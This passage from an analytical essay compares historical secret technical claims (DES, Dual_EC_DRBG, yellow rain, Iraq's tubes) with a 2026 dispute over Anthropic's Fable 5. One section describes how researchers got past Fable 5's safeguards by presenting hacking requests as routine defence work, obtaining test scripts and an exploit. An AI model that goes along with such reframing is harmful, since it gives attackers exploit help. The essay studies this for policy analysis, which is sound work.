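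Coppersmith (1994), who had helped to design the S-boxes at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the design criteria secret because the attack worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had been published.

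One criterion limits how predictable an S-box can be. For any change in the input, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs may produce the same change in the output. An attacker who follows a difference through one S-box therefore guesses correctly at most a quarter of the time, and through n S-boxes with a probability of roughly (1/4)^n or less. Other criteria force the difference to pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The attacker has to predict 12 rounds, which involve at least about 19 S-boxes, so the chance of success is at most about one in 275 billion for each pair of messages.

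Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but readers can check his claim by counting the pairs in the tables, which have been public since the 1970s.

The complaint about the key turned out to be fair. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second, so it had searched about a quarter of the possible keys and could have tried them all in nine and a half days.

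According to the NSA's own history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. EFF's machine could have tried every 48-bit key in under an hour, while a full search of 64-bit keys would have taken more than six years. According to the same history, officials had discussed whether a standard could resist everything except a massive search and still be weak enough for an expensive attack to succeed. The critics were wrong about the trap door but had good reason to suspect the agency's motives. The Senate committee's public summary mentioned the reduced key but not the request for 48 bits.

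After DES was adopted, it took 17 years for a designer to explain the S-boxes and 21 for someone to demonstrate publicly how weak the key had become. A single verdict on whether the NSA was trustworthy about DES would have been wrong about either the S-boxes or the key.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers. Computers usually make them by stretching a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. In June 2006, NIST standardised four methods for doing this, including Dual_EC_DRBG. It was far slower than the alternatives, but a presentation at a NIST workshop had claimed it offered "increased assurance".

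The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The generator's internal state is a secret number, s. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by s and outputs all but 16 bits of the result's x-coordinate. It then multiplies P by s and uses the x-coordinate of that result as the next state.

Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

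d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and anyone who knows it can predict everything the generator produces afterwards, including secret keys. Nobody knows a practical way to work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and used it to compute one point from the other.

The NSA chose the points and did not disclose how. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct what happened from documents that NIST later released. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, asked a contributor named Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that an open procedure could also have generated Q, but the NSA had rejected that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. An open procedure would have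 made it very hard for anyone to know d, and it's difficult to see what legitimate secret it would have exposed. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

Outsiders couldn't find out whether the NSA had kept d, but they could test whether a back door was possible. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a conference in August 2007. They had replaced Q with a point made from a number they knew, and in every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door on purpose.

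NIST kept the method in its standard. It wrote to Bruce Schneier, who had publicly advised against using the method, that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. That was true but unhelpful, because only the NSA would have had evidence that it held the numbers. NIST let users generate their own points but recommended against doing so, and products had to use the NSA's points to pass government certification.

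In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. Scientific American reported that NIST denied it would deliberately weaken a standard. NIST immediately advised against using the method. It dropped the method from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and removed it from the final standard in 2015.

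Nobody has published d, so the case that the NSA could use the back door rests on documents and on its behaviour. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in May 2014 that the NSA had simply wanted a generator for its own use. He also said he had challenged critics to put in their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted such a demonstration the month before. They put their own points into four software libraries and recovered the secret state from encrypted web connections, which took from a few seconds to about three hours when they could guess the generator's other inputs. When another NSA official defended the agency in a mathematical journal, a letter in Notices of the AMS (2015) complained that he never directly denied the back door.

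An outside review of NIST found that it had relied too heavily on the NSA. In one internal draft, beside a section on Dual_EC_DRBG, Kelsey had written "here's the limit of my competence" and asked the NSA's mathematicians, among others, to check it. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more specialists and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CAISI, which is part of NIST, would face the same problem if officials asked it to endorse a result from the NSA's classified AI benchmark. NIST recovered from the affair, and Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe it as still a successful international supplier of strong cryptography.

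### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). In March 1982 he repeated the accusation in a detailed report to Congress, which said that Laotian and Vietnamese forces had used the poisons on Hmong villages in Laos and on Khmer Rouge soldiers and villages in Cambodia.

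Refugees had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. Officials also had leaves with yellow spots, and a university laboratory working for the government had reported finding toxins in a few samples. The government withheld much of its intelligence, including records of how its investigators had interviewed witnesses and tested samples. But other governments and some independent scientists obtained their own samples.

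British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and did not confirm the toxins. Under a microscope, the yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. Some officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to the weapon. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from plants that bees visit, and the grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. In 1984 Meselson went to Thailand with two bee specialists, and they saw that Asian honeybees can leave a shower of yellow droppings over a wide area.

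Spots of bee droppings are about equally likely to appear on leaves whether or not an aircraft has attacked the village, so the yellow spots have almost no value as evidence of such an attack. Identifying the spots as bee droppings does much less to settle whether refugees had suffered some other kind of attack, because bees would have left droppings either way.

The government kept to its original charge, repeating it in its reports on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements from 1984 to 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). Papers that the government began to declassify in 1986 let outsiders examine its investigation in more detail. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, call the allegation discredited, but the United States has never withdrawn it.

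Some researchers and many Hmong refugees still defend at least part of Haig's claim. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), Katz and Singer reviewed a large body of declassified evidence and concluded that it strongly supports the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, although it doesn't allow a definitive judgement. This is a weaker claim than Haig's. Katz had told Meselson in a 2006 email, *BW Attribution Project*, that she believed in "some type" of attack even if the toxin that officials had named was not involved.

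The Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* quotes Meselson and Robinson advising future investigators to avoid leading questions, have an independent laboratory confirm chemical results, and expose hypotheses to wide criticism. Katz, who took the other side, told Meselson that many of the lessons were the same whichever conclusion one reached. The bee explanation had strong support within about three years of Haig's speech, but experts still disagreed more than 25 years after the speech about whether anyone had used a weapon.

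### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, were working on a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, and in the instant before the blast destroyed them, rods around it would direct beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles. The idea helped inspire President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against nuclear attack.

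Edward Teller, who had helped to found the laboratory, described the project very optimistically to senior officials. In December 1983 he wrote to the president's science adviser that the project was ready to move from science to engineering. A year later he told two other officials that a more advanced version about the size of a desk might be able to shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. The journalist William Broad tells this story in *Teller's War* (1992).

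Almost everything about the project was classified, including the test data and Teller's letters, so only people with clearances could object. One of them, Roy Woodruff, ran the laboratory's weapons design work and thought that the letters greatly exaggerated what the tests had shown. He drafted letters to correct Teller's, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send them. Woodruff gave up his post in 1985.

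Scientists at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, found the technical problem. The mirrors in Livermore's instruments could glow when radiation hit them, which made the laser look brighter than it was. Los Alamos competed with Livermore for money and prestige, so its scientists were not disinterested, but the rivalry also gave them a reason to look for mistakes that Livermore's staff had missed.

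Reporters wrote about the measurement problem in 1985, and Woodruff's complaint became public in 1987, nearly four years after Teller's first letter. The government never built a working weapon, and the research had ended by the early 1990s. Teller had told officials that a weapon was close, but the tests fell far short of showing that, though they may well have produced some X-ray laser light.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

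In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained some. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide with walls more than 3 millimetres thick. Those dimensions were awkward for a centrifuge but closely matched those of the artillery rockets Iraq already made.

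Both opinions appeared in the classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. Most agencies sided with the CIA. The Department of Energy said the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, though it agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the centrifuge explanation, and saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort.

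Days later the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. It said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it left out the State Department's broader dissent and the fact that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts. A reader would have taken the disagreement for a minor objection from a minority, when the classified version showed that the agency with the most relevant expertise had dissented. Counting agencies was misleading because several in the majority had no centrifuge specialists of their own and added little independent evidence.

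The Senate committee that had examined DES reviewed the affair in July 2004. It criticised the agencies for removing caveats from the public paper and not saying which agencies had disagreed.

International inspectors could check the claim because they had access to Iraq and had taken no part in the American argument. They examined the factories and documents and interviewed Iraqi staff. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. This was about five months after the CIA published its paper and less than two weeks before the invasion. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, also concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets, and found that Iraq had not restarted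 its nuclear weapons programme.

### How plutonium ages

A nuclear weapon contains a plutonium core called a pit. Radioactive decay damages the plutonium's crystal structure and fills it with tiny helium bubbles. The United States stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989 and stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so officials needed another way to find out how long the existing pits would last. Their lifespan also mattered for the budget, because short-lived pits would justify a large new factory.

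Livermore and Los Alamos studied old pits, as well as plutonium samples mixed with a faster-decaying isotope to speed up ageing. In 2006 the government asked JASON to review the work. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists, many with security clearances, who advise the government on technical questions.

The full study was classified because it dealt with the designs of particular weapons. In the public version, *Pit Lifetime*, JASON concluded that, considering plutonium ageing alone, most types of pit would last more than 100 years, and that there were clear ways to deal with the problem in the types with shorter estimates. An outsider can't recalculate the lifetimes from the summary, but it states the conclusion precisely, limits it to one kind of ageing, and notes that it doesn't apply equally to every type.

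There were good reasons to believe this finding when it came out. The academics on the panel had no obvious stake in whether a new factory was built. The laboratories had also concluded that pits had long lifetimes, even though they could have expected more work if pits had to be replaced soon. Specialists could compare the conclusion with unclassified research on plutonium.

Later evidence mostly supports the finding. In 2012 Livermore reported that plutonium samples aged to the equivalent of 150 years had shown no unexpected problems. In a 2019 letter report, JASON complained that research on ageing had not been given enough priority, and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible as a precaution, but it did not shorten its earlier estimates. Without test explosions, nobody can check directly how a 100-year-old pit would perform, so the finding remains unproved.

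### What separated the sound claims from the unsound ones

| Claim | What others could test | What happened to doubts | Time until strong public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES had no trap door | The published S-boxes | A Senate committee investigated but explained little in public | About 17 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG was secure | The method, but not the origin of Q | A NIST scientist asked the right question, and NIST did not act on the answer | About 7 years |
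| Yellow rain was a toxin weapon | Leaves and yellow spots | Officials went on repeating the charge | About 3 years for the spots; the rest is still disputed |
| The X-ray laser was ready for engineering | Very little | The laboratory's director blocked the letters of correction | 2 to 4 years |
| Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges | The tubes, for people with access | The public paper hid who disagreed | About 5 months |
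| Most pits will last over 100 years | Aged plutonium, for people with access | JASON published the main exceptions | Not fully settled |

The amount of secrecy around a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. For almost two decades, IBM and the NSA refused to explain the S-boxes, but the S-boxes were sound, and it would have been wrong to treat the refusal as proof of a trap door.

Claims were much easier to check when there was an object that the people making the claim did not control. Anyone could analyse the S-boxes, and several laboratories could put a leaf under a microscope. But having the object did not always settle the question. The CIA had the tubes and still misjudged them, partly because it gave too little weight to people who knew more about centrifuges. Outsiders had the whole Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm and could show only that a back door was possible.

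In at least three of the cases, an insider had the right doubt early. Woodruff knew that Teller's letters were wrong, the Department of Energy's specialists recognised the rocket tubes, and Kelsey asked about Q almost two years before NIST published its standard. Protecting dissenters from punishment would have helped Woodruff, but the specialists were already free to disagree in the classified estimate. In their case, the public needed to know who they were and why they disagreed, while Kelsey needed a colleague who understood the answer he got.

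Reviewers with no stake did well when they also had expertise and access. JASON and the international inspectors had both. The Senate committee of 1978 was independent and had access, but it had to rely on others to judge the science, and it was least useful on key length, where scientists disagreed. The Los Alamos case suggests that a competitor can sometimes replace a neutral reviewer if it has access to the data.

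The sound claims were also narrower. Coppersmith described how the S-boxes resist one attack, and JASON estimated how long plutonium would last. Haig, Teller and the CIA each drew a much larger conclusion from a measurement, Haig about Soviet policy, Teller about a missile shield, and the CIA about Iraq's intentions. Such a conclusion can be wrong even if the measurement is partly right.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of protected dissent from the effects of physical samples or disinterested reviewers, and warning signs are easy to spot in cases whose outcomes are already known.

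### Why famous cases give no base rate

The error rate in this list, about half, is not a reliable estimate for all secret technical claims. People remember and investigate claims that caused a scandal or helped to start a war, while thousands of routine classified measurements attract no attention.

Suppose officials make 1,000 secret technical claims and 50 of them are wrong. If half of the wrong claims become famous but only 1% of the correct ones do, the famous cases will include 25 wrong claims and about 10 correct ones. Someone who studied only the famous cases would think roughly 70% of secret claims were wrong, when the true figure was 5%.

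There is also a bias in the other direction, because some wrong claims stay classified and outsiders never learn of them. Without the Snowden leaks, Dual_EC_DRBG might still be a suspicious standard with no proven fault. Since nobody knows the size of either bias, the cases can't supply the prior probability for a new finding. They are more useful for suggesting questions to ask, such as whether any agency with relevant expertise disagreed and whether anyone outside the issuing agency has a sample.

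### Where the comparison with AI fails

These checks were slow. The truth about DES was still useful after 20 years because hundreds of products still used the cipher. But developers replace AI models within months, so even a check as fast as the Iraq inspections, which took five months, could come after the model has been replaced. A late check could still show whether an agency tends to exaggerate, which would help in weighing its later findings.

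Private companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, whereas the government held most of the key records in these cases, apart from IBM's design notes, and investigators could eventually obtain them. Bernstein and colleagues relied partly on documents that NIST had released after freedom-of-information requests. Such a request to the NSA or CAISI will not produce a developer's training records that the agency never had, and the law lets agencies withhold trade secrets that companies have given them. A company can also delete a model or its logs before anyone asks for them.

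An S-box table doesn't change after publication, and an aluminium tube can be stored and measured again later. Among AI models, only downloadable ones such as Kimi K3 stay as reliably available for later checks, so governments' findings about them are the most likely to build up a track record like the one DES eventually gave the NSA.

A dangerous capability is also harder to establish than the purpose of Iraq's tubes. The question of whether they were for rockets had a definite answer, and inspectors could look for the factory. A model's score depends heavily on the test conditions. If a later tester gets a different result, the first finding may have been wrong or the two may have tested different things, and only someone with the original agency's records could tell which.

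## The costs of overclaiming and of dismissal

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a security finding that it has not published. Anthropic took both models offline for every customer, and the government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The officials probably gave too much weight to a narrow finding. The AI scientist Yann LeCun had made the opposite mistake in April. When Anthropic warned about the hacking skills of an earlier model, he dismissed the alarm as "drama", though the warning was largely sound.

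### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block potentially harmful hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. The Miami Herald cited a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government had not objected.

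Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards. Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes their unpublished paper, which Anthropic had shown her because she specialises in software vulnerabilities. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. It refused to look for security problems until the researchers presented the work as routine defence. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing repairs to the code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may refer to the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack.

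Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June and then with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies' models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that an official told Politico the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof".

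The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, saying it needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government treats giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

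### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the following day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

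Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Another source, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

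The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei evidently declined to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon, since Cai and Haslett describe him defending the safeguards in three calls with officials. But that doesn't mean he refused to repair it, and Anthropic did repair it within weeks. The complaint about verbal evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, and by that evening Anthropic had read a report it believed was the basis for the order. However, it still did not have the government's reasons for thinking the bypass was dangerous.

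### The missing baseline

Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit demonstration.

An attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to another model, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevents only the harm that the attacker could not do with the alternatives. If Anthropic's results are right, that harm was close to zero for the tasks in Amazon's report.

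Officials could reply that they were worried about what else the bypass might unlock. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. That is a good reason to worry about a bypass that gives access to Mythos's full abilities, but the demonstration was poor evidence that this one did. Even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, so either a serious bypass or a trivial one would have let Fable 5 write it, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

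A better test would be whether Fable 5, after the bypass, could do a task that Mythos 5 can do and the weaker models can't. Amazon's researchers had already run Mythos and Anthropic's Claude Opus alongside Fable 5, so they had much of what they needed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but neither it nor the government has published such a test.

Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to go public. It chose which models to compare and did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models needed more help. Outsiders could easily repeat most of the comparison if they had Amazon's test material, because the other models are widely available.

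Moussouris supports Anthropic's reading, arguing that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work that the model is supposed to do. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she is not obviously on Anthropic's side, but Anthropic chose to show her the paper. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of other security specialists said that other models could reproduce the results. The signatures are good evidence about what other models can do, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so they are not dozens of independent checks of Amazon's finding.

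Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has this verdict only from Anthropic, without the tests behind it. If confirmed, it would be valuable support, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and had little reason to embarrass that department. Even so, safeguards that are very strong overall can still have a gap.

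### What the government has not published

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the rules for this type of letter did not require them to.

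The department has said that CAISI makes such assessments, while Anthropic cites CAISI's researchers to defend the safeguards in place at the time. Both could be right if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was too high. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's assessment and its date to find out.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick for this kind of evidence on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions. They asked about the technical evaluations behind the order, who had taken part in them, and whether other publicly available models had the same capability. They requested an answer by 26 June and said they would accept a classified meeting if necessary. The department does not appear to have published an answer.

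The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos.

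If officials already wanted controls, they might have acted on almost any bad news about Fable 5, so their response is weaker evidence of how serious the bypass was. The comparison with weaker models, however well done, would also not address one of their main concerns. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. The phrase refers to a product reaching people who shouldn't have it, which could cover either concern.

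Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration and Anthropic were already fighting over military use of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether security was the real reason. Sacks denied any connection. A published assessment, even without the technical details, would have helped the administration answer this charge.

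### What the controls cost and what they achieved

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Officials can reasonably argue that they got a repair that Anthropic had at first thought unnecessary. They also got a promise of earlier and broader access to future models.

The repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then passes them to a weaker model. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about restrictions on coding tasks and on basic questions in biology, although the biology restrictions may have had another cause. In a separate post, Moussouris argues that oversensitive safeguards hurt defenders because they make software bugs harder to find without removing them.

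Fable 5's users went without it for more than two weeks. Mythos 5 was also unavailable for two weeks, and only some American organisations got it back on 26 June. These organisations had been using it to find flaws in their own software, so controls meant to prevent cyberattacks also removed a tool for defending against them.

Other developers noticed, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The threat of controls may make developers more cooperative, but it could also make people slower to report bypasses if they think a report could take a product off the market. Herrera and Nolan describe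 Amazon employees joking that their company had "snitched".

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic benefits from a scale that makes its own incident look minor, but officials would have been wise to ask how far the bypass went beyond existing tools before they sent the letter.

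### The dismissal of Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Within days, officials in London were discussing the risk to banks, and Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had reportedly summoned the heads of major American banks. Others called the announcement hype, according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

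LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote that "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports. He was replying to the security company Aisle, which had said that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

Aisle's baseline was unfair. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* explains that Aisle told the small models which parts of the code to look at and gave them hints about the type of bug. Recognising a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than finding one in a whole operating system. The experiment showed that small models could do part of the work, and perhaps that a well-designed search could make them useful. It did not show that they could replace Mythos Preview.

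The sceptics were right about some of the details. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit 72% of the time, but nearly always using the same two bugs, which developers had since fixed. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that its success rate fell to 4.4% without those bugs. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a researcher who noted that the model's well-known attack on Firefox required common security features to be off.

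LeCun was wrong to treat Anthropic's whole warning as a delusion, though he could fairly have said that the company had oversold particular results. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network, which supported the main warning but not the most alarming claims.

Records of real attacks are a poor way to judge LeCun's remark. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, although Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised outsiders gained access to it in April. If defenders used the model to find flaws and fixed them before attackers could exploit them, the warning helped prevent the attacks that would have proved it right. A rise in attacks would not prove LeCun wrong either, unless investigators could show that attackers had used a model of this class and not a cheaper one.

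The remark probably did little harm, because banks and governments took precautions anyway. It would have done more harm if the people responsible for repairing software had believed it.

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 needs the same care because it also rests on weaker models doing what a stronger one had done. Aisle's hints made its comparison misleading. Anthropic's is more convincing because Amazon had also given Fable 5 the code, so no model had to search for a target. Still, readers would need to see the prompts to be sure the weaker models had received no extra hints.

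### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Some critics of the Mythos announcement compared it with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a language model that it called too dangerous to release in full and that now looks very weak. People fear that a false alarm makes later warnings easier to dismiss. Weather researchers have studied this effect in more depth, because tornado warnings are frequent and often wrong. In 2008, about three-quarters of the tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms.

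In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to test whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, a share one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

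They also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. The National Weather Service therefore could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression didn't account for, such as how easily residents can reach a shelter. Researchers have also surveyed people about their behaviour directly, with mixed results. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents had little idea how common false alarms were in their county.

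A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common even reported being more likely to take shelter. However, people may not do in a storm what they tell a researcher. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may increase deaths, but they do not suggest that the public stops listening after a few of them.

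Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI safety findings. Someone who shelters from a tornado loses perhaps an hour and soon learns whether it came. A company that withdraws a model loses far more, and if the finding is classified, it may never learn whether the alarm was false. When nobody can check an agency's warnings, their accuracy can't raise or lower people's trust in it. A few public disputes, such as the one over Fable 5, may then affect the agency's reputation more than its error rate does.

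### When each mistake costs more

Suppose an agency receives ten alarms, one of which is real. Acting on an alarm costs $20 million, and the real danger would do $300 million of avoidable harm. Acting on all ten would cost $200 million and prevent $300 million of harm, leaving the country $100 million better off than if the agency ignored them all. But if the nine false alarms lead a third of companies to ignore the agency's advice when the real danger comes, acting on all ten prevents only $200 million of harm, which is no more than it costs.

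Now suppose a quick comparison with other models would expose six of the nine false alarms. The agency would act four times, spend $80 million, and be $220 million ahead if companies still followed its advice. The figures are invented, but they show why a quick check can be worth more than a general policy of caution or scepticism.

Overclaiming does the most harm when the response is broad, many people depend on the product, and attackers have good substitutes. All three applied to Fable 5, if Anthropic's comparison is right. Overclaiming also damages trust more if the agency will soon need companies to act on another secret finding.

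Dismissing a warning is most damaging when the capability is new, the harm would be hard to reverse, and defenders have little time before others catch up. Mythos Preview fits this description better. Acting on the warning also took little extra effort for most organisations, because the usual response was to install security updates sooner, which they needed anyway. A bank that did this in April lost little even if LeCun was right.

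The same reasoning gives some support to the officials who acted in June. They could lift an export control in 18 days, but nobody could have recalled a working attack once criminals had it. If they had good evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, a short suspension was defensible even if disaster was fairly unlikely. They could also have asked for tighter monitoring and a block on the reported technique while CAISI ran the same code through a few other models. A rough comparison would not have taken long. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order said the company had already found other public models that could discover the same flaws.

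## How scientists and journalists can report such findings

Few people read an agency's own account of a secret test. Officials are more likely to learn of the result from a scientific review, and the public from a news story. Scientists and journalists therefore have to decide whether to include a finding they can't check, and how to word it if they do.

### Should an uncheckable result enter the scientific record?

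One option is to leave the finding out. Scientists trust published results partly because rivals can repeat them and have a reason to look for mistakes. Rivals can't repeat a secret result. Once a review cites it, later papers can cite the review and easily omit the warning that nobody had checked the original. An agency could also release only the results that suit it and still get scientific credit for them.

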